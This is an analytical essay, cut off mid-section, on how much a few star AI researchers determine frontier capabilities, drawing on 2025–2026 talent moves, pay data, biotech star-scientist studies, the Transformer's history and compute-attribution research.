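# How far a few star researchers determine the course of frontier AI capabilities and safety norms

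## What the question means and who the researchers are

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete hard for a small number of researchers. A star researcher is someone among the very top contributors to a field. Fame and pay are imperfect signs of that. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how far such researchers determine what AI can do, how fast it improves and how carefully companies develop it. The answer matters for decisions about employment contracts, immigration and the control of computing hardware.

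On Wednesday June 17, 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, said he would leave for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Two days later, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), John Jumper said he would leave Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Shazeer is a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. Jumper and Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, write that Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion less than two years earlier to bring Shazeer and part of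 his team back from his startup, Character.AI, and that he has been credited as a key figure in Gemini's catching up with ChatGPT. If he deserves that credit, OpenAI was gaining someone who shapes the course of AI, but the week's moves matter little if other people at Google would have done much the same work at much the same time.

A researcher might determine the course of AI by raising the level of capability (what the best system can do on a given date), by raising the speed at which that level climbs, or by changing its direction. Direction includes which abilities a lab pursues, whether it publishes its methods, and what it tests before a release, so safety practice belongs here. A person can matter a great deal for one of the three and hardly at all for the others. For example, Hassabis decided to make AlphaFold widely available at no cost, which caused friction inside Google, according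 to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. That decision settled who could use the system but did not make its predictions more accurate.

### What labs run on

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, with Meta, xAI and a few Chinese companies close to them in capability. Their main material input is compute, the computing power used to train models, run experiments and serve users. All three uses draw on the same chips, so even rich labs complain of shortages.

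Effective compute is compute multiplied by how efficiently current methods turn it into capability. If a lab triples its hardware and also finds a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation, its effective compute rises sixfold. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves a system in this way. The best-known example is the Transformer, which was described in a public paper.

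Other know-how is never written down. This tacit knowledge passes mainly through working with someone who has it, such as a feel for which wobbles in a training run are harmless and which mean the run can't be saved. According to Axios' account of the June moves, the most coveted researchers bring more than papers and code. They also have good judgment about what to work on, have already run very large experiments, and can persuade other scientists in demand to join them. The judgment is often called research taste, the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worth the compute. The ability to recruit is a different sort of asset, since a lab could benefit from the people who follow a famous hire even if the hire contributed no ideas.

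### Credit and counterfactual advance

A person's counterfactual advance is how much sooner something happened because of them. Suppose a researcher finds a better training method in January, and a rival lab would have found it independently in July. Her advance is six months, however famous she is. If T is the date when the method appeared and T′ is the date when it would have appeared had she gone into another field, the advance is T′ − T. Historians can usually establish T, but nobody can observe T′.

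The substitute who determines T′ may work in the researcher's own lab. If a colleague there would have found the method in March, the researcher's advance shrinks to two months, and the lab would still have beaten its rival by four months without her. So a lab's lead over other labs can be much larger than any one member's contribution.

A researcher can also bring discoveries forward without making the field progress faster. Suppose the January method doubles effective compute. The frontier is then higher from January to July than it otherwise would have been, and the same from July on. If she does this every year with unrelated methods, the field stays six months ahead of its original timetable, but its average speed doesn't change. The field speeds up when each discovery depends on the one before. If nobody can start looking for a second method until someone has found the first, and she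 saves six months on each, the second arrives a year early and the third eighteen months early. Much of the disagreement about stars is over which of these cases AI research resembles more.

Credit is assigned by different criteria. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, and two of them received the Nobel. Earlier methods from a group led by Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, helped lay the groundwork. After DeepMind dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team, John Moult, who co-founded the blind test that AlphaFold2 had won, told Scientific American that he doubted the move would seriously affect the usefulness of the work, "because other people are now doing it, too." His comment is evidence about the effect of losing the team in 2026. It doesn't show how much sooner AlphaFold arrived because the team existed, which could be years.

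Job titles also mislead. When Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job in August 2026, Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, had already been running DeepMind day to day. Gemini's record is similarly hard to attribute to one person. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes Gemini 3 outperforming its rivals in late 2025 and its successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missing three release deadlines in 2026. DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on the low priority the company had given coding since the summer of 2025. Shazeer co-led Gemini from 2024 until his departure. Anyone who credits him with the rise also has to explain the slump, and both probably depended a good deal on decisions and resources beyond any one person.

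Pay is a third measure, and it can differ from the other two. It reflects what an employer will spend to hire someone, which includes the value of keeping them from a rival. A six-month lead may be worth billions to one company even when the field as a whole gains nothing. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who suspected that OpenAI had hired prominent staff from the startup Thinking Machines partly to hurt its fundraising. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, some of the money spent on those hires bought no research. Conversely, an academic may publish a decisive idea years before someone else would have, and still earn an ordinary salary.

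### Why job moves are weak evidence

Comparing a lab before and after a star arrives is an unreliable way to measure the star's effect, because researchers choose when and where to move. For example, a star might join a lab because its models have been gaining ten points a year on some benchmark. If the models gain another ten points the next year, the comparison would count all ten as her effect, when her true effect may have been zero.

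Departures raise the same problem. DeepMind employees told Nolan that frustration at being behind was one cause of the exits, so the slump was already driving people out and cannot simply be a result of their leaving. Meta's hiring can mislead in a similar way. Reuters' *Zuckerberg Poached Long List of Top AI Talent for Meta* (2025) places the company's hiring drive after senior departures and a poor reception for its Llama 4 model. The model that follows an unusually weak one will tend to be better whoever builds it, so new recruits may get credit for an improvement they did not cause.

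Hires also seldom happen without other changes. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something underperforms, Google habitually responds with a huge reorganisation that moves compute and priorities around. When the people, chips and goals all change in the same few months, comparing dates can't separate their effects.

Economists who study science therefore look for mobility shocks, which are events such as deaths, expulsions or new laws that move or remove people for reasons unrelated to their work. Nearly all the well-known moves of 2025 and 2026 were choices, and researchers may choose to leave a laboratory because it is already declining. These moves are therefore a poor measure of any one researcher's effect, though they illustrate the market well.

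### The moves of 2025 and 2026

Meta intensified the contest for researchers in mid-2025. On June 27 it signed four from OpenAI, named by Gurman and Wagner (2025) as Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Within days Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sent staff a memo about a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI to bring Wang over. The memo listed eleven other recruits. According to Siegler's *Zuck's Eleven*, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the startup Sesame. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

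New companies built around famous founders lost people too. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, runs Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta late that year. In January 2026, co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, and the two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. By June, Zoph was leaving OpenAI for a second time. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Lilian Weng then became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She reportedly left to work at OpenAI on AI systems that help improve later ones. Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had already lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta.

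In 2026 attention shifted to Google. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left early in the year to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. After Shazeer and Jumper left in June, two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic. On August 5, Hassabis moved to a chairman's role. The same day, news came that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, was leaving to found a company, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Google is an investor in the company, so his departure was unlike the defections in June. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese report on the Google departures.

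Researchers explain little when they announce a move. Shazeer mentioned a difficult decision and an amazing team. 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese analysis, attributed his move to impatience with slow internal approvals, which had also preceded his first exit from Google in 2021. Kahn and Goldman's source said the Thinking Machines departures had more to do with money than anything else, though the two reporters add scarce compute and an unclear product plan as likely causes. DeepMind staff describe burnout and colleagues hurrying to join OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Some researchers told Axios that their opportunity was closing, since AI may soon automate part of what makes them expensive. Others care about access to compute, or about whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly. Alex Turner, of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in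 June 2026 over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

Moves by named researchers make up a tiny part of the labour market. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, presents figures from the data company Zeki on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's ratio of hires to exits fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, so the lab was still growing. Its number of specialists in language and multimodal models probably rose too, although Zeki reports a "net loss" in those areas. Zeki bases that finding on specialists making up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. That difference shifted the mix of skills, but with two people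 joining for each one who left, about 31 specialists would have joined for every 19 who left. Such data cannot show whether the replacements were as good.

Lists of individual moves are even less reliable. Three articles on one website give different counts for roughly the same period, January 2025 to August 2026. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14 moves, Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) lists 43, and Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* (2026) lists 48. All three depend on press coverage, which favors famous people. Even 48 moves would be about one for every 435 people in Zeki's data.

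There are three competing answers to whether those few moves matter out of proportion to their number. The first is that a few exceptional people set the course of AI, because their ideas and judgment come well before anyone else's would. The second is that computing power and widely shared ideas set it, so when one person misses a discovery, someone else soon makes it. The third is that teams and organisations have the most influence, because they turn talent and computing power into working systems and decide how carefully to build them.

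## The case that a few people set the course

The view that a few people set the course of AI starts from the unequal output of researchers. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied 327 "star" scientists in the early biotechnology industry. Grabmeier's *Biotech Firms Develop Where Star Scientists Worked, Study Shows* reports that these stars published almost 22 times as many articles as the average scientist in their field. Part of that gap exists because the three researchers chose their stars for high output. Heads of large laboratories also often put their names on work that others did.

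There is also reason to expect large differences in productivity among AI researchers, who may need to devise algorithms, write reliable code and coordinate thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay on why labs pay so much, points out that if such skills multiply together, a few people will be far more productive than everyone else. For example, someone 20% better than a colleague at each of five skills would be about two and a half times as productive.

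The next premise is that compute for experiments is scarce. Researchers have many more ideas than their lab can test at full scale, so a person with good research taste saves compute by discarding weak ideas early. A few researchers are also good at what the industry calls "yolo runs", training runs that combine many ambitious changes at once. Most people would need to test the changes one at a time to be sure each worked.

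The argument also needs the premise that a lab can't make up for lacking a researcher with better judgement by hiring more good ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something from three of them and a very good researcher from two, so the star gets 50% more out of the same chips. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all learn from the same two experiments.

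This example depends heavily on the overlap. If two very good researchers each learned from two of the ten experiments at random, independently of each other, the chance that both would miss a given experiment would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Together they would learn from 3.6 of the ten on average and beat the star. If they had exactly one experiment in common, they would tie with her. So the premise holds where the better researcher sees everything the others see and something more. That is plausible for diagnosing a faulty training run, but seems less so for thinking up new methods, where people with different backgrounds often have different ideas.

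When star researchers learn independently, each additional one also adds less, because their insights overlap. If three stars each learned from three of the same ten experiments at random, the first would contribute three insights, the second would add 2.1 on average, and the third about 1.5. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of one more researcher of the same quality falls exponentially, for much the same reason.

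The last premise is that labs have good reason to know what their researchers are worth, and pay them accordingly. In July 2025 Fortune reported that Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years. Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and exceptional share performance, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. He refused it, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.

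Before Meta's hiring drive, OpenAI paid 29 technical staff base salaries of $200,000 to $530,000, and Anthropic paid 14 people $300,000 to $690,000, according to visa filings reported in PYMNTS's *AI Startups*. Those figures exclude shares and bonuses. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn around a million dollars a year in total, and that the superstars earn more than ten times as much.

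The largest figures need some caution. Meta disputed reports of offers far above $100 million, according to Upstarts Media. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* explains that some of the money also replaces shares that recruits forfeit by leaving their old employer. Even so, stars earn far more than their colleagues, and people who run labs talk as if the gap were justified. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said that money and other resources were easy to get and that keeping his team stable was perhaps his only real risk, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, a Chinese commentary on researchers leaving big companies (万, 2026). His remark is about a team, though, so it only partly supports the view that individuals matter.

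### The superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen offered an explanation of why a few people in some occupations earn so much more than the rest. In his superstar effect, a small difference in quality can produce a huge difference in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger quantity of lesser work is a poor substitute for the best.

Recorded music meets both conditions. A singer can serve another million listeners at almost no extra cost, and two mediocre songs do not make up for one that people love. A truck driver can drive only one truck at a time, and two average drivers can carry more than one excellent driver. US wage data fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

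An employer can afford to pay a researcher up to V × d more than the next-best candidate, where V is the value of everything the researcher's work affects and d is the proportional improvement they bring over that candidate. When V is several billion dollars, a 1% improvement justifies a premium of tens of millions.

According to Epoch AI, AI researchers meet Rosen's conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one improvement can reach all of them at once. The other condition holds because compute is scarce, so a lab can't run more experiments just by hiring more researchers. Competition adds to the effect, because a lab that believes the winner of a race will collect an enormous prize will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning.

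If a hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute, a person who raises the yield of that compute by 1% gives the lab as much as another $100 million of chips would. At a lab with a tenth of the budget, the same person would be worth $10 million. A lab that cannot buy more chips at any price might reasonably pay more than either figure.

### What pay shows about ability

The superstar effect means a small advantage in ability can justify very high pay, which makes pay weaker evidence of exceptional ability. An offer of $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year, would break even for the lab in the example if the recruit improved the yield of its compute by 0.75% more than the next-best candidate would. An observer who sees only the salary cannot tell whether the recruit is much better than the next-best candidate and works with a small budget, or is only slightly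 better and works with a large one.

A small advantage in research skill saves a lab little time. If research progress is proportional to what a lab gets from its compute, a researcher who raises that yield by 1% lets the lab finish a year's research less than four days early. The star in Epoch AI's ten experiments, who gets 50% more out of them, would let it finish in eight months. The first researcher might easily be worth $100 million a year and still barely change the history of AI. The view that a few people set the course holds only if researchers like the second exist, and high salaries alone can't show that they do. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality, although some tests try to measure parts of it, including research taste.

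Pay in China also suggests that market size matters a great deal. Top annual packages there reach about 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Meta's $75 million a year is about 27 times that annual figure. 万 mentions a rumoured total package of nearly 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, for one former DeepSeek researcher. Chinese companies build models close to the American ones in capability, so it is hard to believe that their best researchers are 27 times less able. American labs have more money and larger markets, and they bid against one another.

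*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best long-run data on pay. It links publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 people who published mainly on AI or neighboring topics. Between 2001 and 2021, the threshold for the top 1% of pay in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year, in 2015 dollars, while the threshold in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two thresholds grew fivefold, compared with 75% among scientists in general.

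These figures probably understate the highest pay. They include income from exercised options and vested shares but not unexercised options or capital gains, and they end before the bidding of 2025. They also leave out anyone who never published. Still, they show that top pay began to climb steeply in the early 2010s, when researchers first combined large sets of labeled images, graphics chips and neural networks. Akcigit and colleagues conclude that this combination sharply raised the expected productivity of frontier research. The best researchers became more valuable because they had better data and machines, so their pay could triple without any change in their talent.

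The same team also compared researchers who left a university for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. The first group's earnings rose 63% relative to the second's. The two groups' output of papers and patents had followed similar paths before the move, so a sudden difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gain. Much of it probably came from the new employer's ability to pay. Three years after the move, the researchers who went to industry were also publishing 64% fewer papers a year, which makes it harder for outsiders to see what the best-paid researchers contribute.

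A lab that hires a star researcher is paying for more than research talent. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, so hiring one may save a lab the cost of repeating them. Part of the pay is also for managing teams, which many of them do, and part is for keeping them from rivals. Epoch AI compares such bidding to high-frequency traders spending huge sums to complete a trade slightly faster.

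Labs also pay for fame itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a former head of North American recruiting at DeepMind, who compared a big name to a star quarterback who attracts other players. The economist Moshe Adler has long argued that stars need not be more talented than their rivals, because audiences gain from following an artist whom others already know. His *Stardom and Talent* (2005) notes that economists still disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts. Something similar could happen at AI labs if recruits follow a famous name because others do.

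Employers may also misjudge ability, and Epoch AI concedes that labs might be wrong about how much researcher quality matters. Investors are no more reliable. 万 writes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in market value during trading after Jeff Dean's departure became public. But three senior colleagues left with Dean, and Hassabis changed jobs the same day, so the fall is weak evidence of what Dean alone was worth.

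Labs also spend heavily on their other employees. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in shares in 2025. That comes to about $6 billion, or 80 times the annual value of a $300 million four-year package. A company that thought only a few people mattered would have little reason to spend so much on the rest.

### Star scientists and the birth of biotechnology

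Biotechnology offers evidence that does not depend on salaries. After scientists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, hundreds of American companies began to use the technique. Zucker, Darby and Brewer studied why these companies appeared where they did, and published their main results in 1998. They defined a star as someone who by 1990 had recorded more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting them. The team collected the stars' articles by hand and used the affiliations on them to locate every author (Zucker and Darby 1998, *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*).

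The team then compared these locations with those of 751 US firms active in biotechnology in 1990. Of these, 511 were new companies devoted to the field, 150 were new units of existing companies, and 90 were hard to classify. Where and when stars were publishing was a key predictor of where and when firms entered the industry. Federal research money and prestigious universities also attracted firms, but the stars had an effect beyond both. Local venture capital had no effect once the team accounted for the other factors, and Brewer concluded that the companies had gone to where the scientists were.

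Stars might have helped nearby firms because news of their discoveries leaked out through seminars and conversations in bars, or because they worked with particular firms. Data from California favor the second explanation. Firms there seemed to benefit from being near universities with productive stars, but the whole benefit went to firms whose scientists had coauthored articles with the stars. Zucker and Darby infer that new knowledge is hard to learn without working with its discoverers. They expect this advantage to fade as graduate programs begin to teach the methods.

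These findings fit the idea that stars created the industry's centers, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Scientists were counted as stars based on their discoveries up to 1990, when many of the firms had already existed for years. A company's money and laboratory might have helped a scientist make enough discoveries to qualify. Zucker and Darby found that stars published more while they had ties to firms than before or after. They reasonably take this as a sign that business helps science, but it also means that firms helped to make some of the stars.

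Stars also move to places that are good for business. In *State Incentives for Innovation, Star Scientists, and Jobs*, Moretti and Wilson (2013) estimate that when a US state introduces subsidies for biotechnology employers, its number of stars rises by about 15% over three years, and that a research tax incentive that lowers the cost of capital by 10% raises the number by 22%. They report that most of the increase comes from scientists moving in from other states. A cluster of stars and firms might therefore form partly because the same policy attracted both.

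Institutions also affected how much influence stars had. In Japan, national university professors could not start companies on the side, and regulations kept most new ventures from raising money. The stars' publishing still helped determine where Japanese firms entered, but significantly less than in the United States.

Even if stars caused the clusters, the study is mainly about where the industry grew. If the leading scientists of San Francisco and Boston had worked in Chicago, Chicago might have become the center of biotechnology without the industry arriving any sooner or later. Stars can determine which city or company gets ahead without making the field advance much sooner than it otherwise would. Their effect on which company gets ahead is enough to justify high pay at AI labs, since each lab wants to be the place where the industry grows.

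### The Transformer

The Transformer is probably the clearest case of individuals changing the direction of AI. In early 2017, leading translation systems used recurrent networks, which had to read a sentence one word at a time, so chips that could do thousands of calculations at once were idle much of the time. Many systems also used attention, a method from 2014 that lets a network weigh how relevant each word is to the one it is working on. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence and relied on attention, so their model could process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training.

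"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, lists its eight contributors as equal, in random order, and describes in a footnote what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer devised several of the central components, including a way to run many attention calculations side by side. The others built and tested variants and wrote much of the software. The larger of the paper's two main models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat every earlier system on a standard test of English-to-German translation. Many laboratories could have afforded that final run, so the advance did not depend on a budget that only Google had.

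It is less clear who would have developed the Transformer if its eight inventors had not. Their paper names three earlier designs that also aimed to reduce step-by-step processing, one each from Google, DeepMind and Facebook. All three used convolutions, which combine information from neighboring words. Facebook published its model in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper. Several groups had noticed the same problem and found partial solutions, as often happens with discoveries, so a faster translation model did not depend on these eight people.

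Nobody knows when someone else would have built a model around attention alone, or whether a convolutional design would have worked nearly as well at the scale of today's systems. With so many groups working on the problem, a delay of many years seems unlikely, but a delay of one or two years is quite possible, and that would be a large effect for eight people to have.

"Attention Is All You Need" also changed what other researchers and companies did. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of young academic AI researchers leaving each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the share going to other employers stayed flat. They suggest that the Transformer favored companies with a lot of data and hardware, though other things changed in those years too. Companies could use the design without hiring its eight inventors. OpenAI employed none of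 them when it released the first GPT model, which was based on the Transformer, in June 2018, a year after the paper came out.

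## The case that computing power and shared ideas set the course

OpenAI could build on the Transformer without employing its inventors, which fits the view that capability mostly follows compute. On this view, the ideas that turn compute into capability come from shared papers, code and gossip, so several groups are usually close to the next idea, and without any one researcher it would arrive only slightly later.

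The compute used to train the largest models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The ability of Anthropic's researchers cannot have grown nearly as fast.

### Discoveries with more than one discoverer

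In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at roughly the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The essay *Progression of the Inevitable* also reports that two scientists independently predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846, and that more than one chemist liquefied oxygen within about a month.

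The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, lawyers, engineers and Marxists had all repeatedly pointed to simultaneous discovery over the previous century and a half.

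Ogburn and Thomas searched for duplicates, so their list can't show what share of all inventions had a second inventor. It is also a poor guide to how long the world would have waited for an invention without its first inventor. One of Merton's examples is more useful for that. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them again without knowing of his work. In such a case, the date of the second discovery directly gives T′, the date when the field would have had the result without him. Cavendish found what is now Ohm's law around 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827, so even a discovery that others are certain to make can take decades longer without the first discoverer. The delay would presumably be far shorter for most AI methods, because thousands of people have the same papers and similar chips.

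*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the version of the argument that AI researchers know best. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), looked back over 70 years of the field and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to plan as if their compute will stay the same, so they build human knowledge into their systems for a quick gain. Then computation gets much cheaper, and general methods overtake those systems. This is a good reason to doubt clever work that substitutes human knowledge for computation, but it is compatible with a few people mattering a great deal because they invented the general methods.

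AI also has a record of fast followers. DeepMind presented AlphaFold2's results at the end of 2020 but did not publish the details. A small academic team knew the broad outline of the design, but not the specific architecture or training methods. It published its own system, RoseTTAFold, about seven months later, on July 15, 2021. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay on whether labs with little compute can compete, puts RoseTTAFold's accuracy at roughly 80% and AlphaFold2's at roughly 90%, both read off a chart. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

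Other labs were even faster to copy reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other labs followed within months of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

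All these followers knew that the thing worked. Once one lab has shown that something is possible, others will put a lot of effort into it. A small academic team took roughly seven months to get close to AlphaFold2, but the field might have waited a good deal longer for such a system if DeepMind had never built it. Fast copying shortens the time a star can keep a lab ahead of its rivals, but it is much weaker evidence about when a breakthrough would first have come without her.

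### What separates 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far differences between language models come from compute, and how far from techniques that one company has and others lack. They gathered data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. For each model they calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. They then fitted this equation:

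ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is a model's score corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. The period effect is the same for all models released in one of three periods and represents progress shared across the field. The developer effect is the same for all models from one company and represents its proprietary techniques. The model effect is what remains after accounting for the other terms.

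The estimate of β was 0.789, so a tenfold rise in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. A model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Any other effect of size e on the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/β). For example, with compute and developer held fixed, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than those from the first. Shared progress therefore made each unit of compute about 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024.

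By this measure, developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Models from the same company differed too. After accounting for developer and period effects, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is specific to the model. At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. Between the best scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by about 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while model-specific effects subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size. Technique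 mattered far more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and proprietary techniques contributing about equally. On this evidence, better methods let a lab build small models with much less compute, but building the best model depends mainly on having more chips.

The frontier result is weaker than it looks, partly because Llama 2 was not really at the frontier. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was stronger and far larger. Compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, which came out 19 months later. At the fivefold yearly growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute would rise about 13-fold in 19 months. With a slope of 0.79, a 13-fold rise adds only 0.9 to the log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress. According to the same report, algorithmic efficiency has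 also improved two- to sixfold a year. If so, better methods account for 30–53% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

Some of the compute figures are doubtful as well. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or the amount of its training data, so its figure is based on an outsider's estimates. When Mertens and colleagues drop such estimates, the top model becomes DeepSeek-V3, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 16 times Epoch AI's figure for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, probably because the formula counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters when the model uses only 37 billion on any one token. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute's contribution since Llama 2 falls from 1.5 to about 0.6, slightly below that of shared progress. This is only a rough check, since corrected data would change the slope too.

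The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, because nobody outside the labs knew how much compute those models used while answering. When the three researchers included them, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. The main result comes from a single benchmark. On a test of hard mathematics, the share due to compute at the frontier was 73% in the last period, and the spread between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The developer effects for some companies that pay heavily for stars are too imprecise to support a conclusion. OpenAI's effect corresponds to about a tenfold difference in compute, but its standard error is almost as large as the effect.

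Even with perfect data, this method would leave most of the question about star researchers unanswered. It compares models with one another, and almost all of them descend from the Transformer, so whatever its inventors contributed to all of them is part of the constant and can't be measured separately. Similarly, if one researcher published a technique in 2023 and every lab adopted it, her contribution would be counted as shared progress in the period effect. This comparison therefore can't show whether the 7.5-fold gain came from thousands of people or from five.

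Compute also doesn't grow by itself, because somebody had to decide that larger models were worth the money before seeing the results. Google had employed most of the Transformer's inventors and owned far more chips than OpenAI, but OpenAI scaled the design up to GPT-3 in 2020. A person who brought that decision forward by a year may have done more for the field than most inventors of methods, but a study like this would count her work as compute.

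### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Some of the most valuable ideas help little without a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the gain, they trained small Transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same result. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested cut it by less than a factor of ten together.

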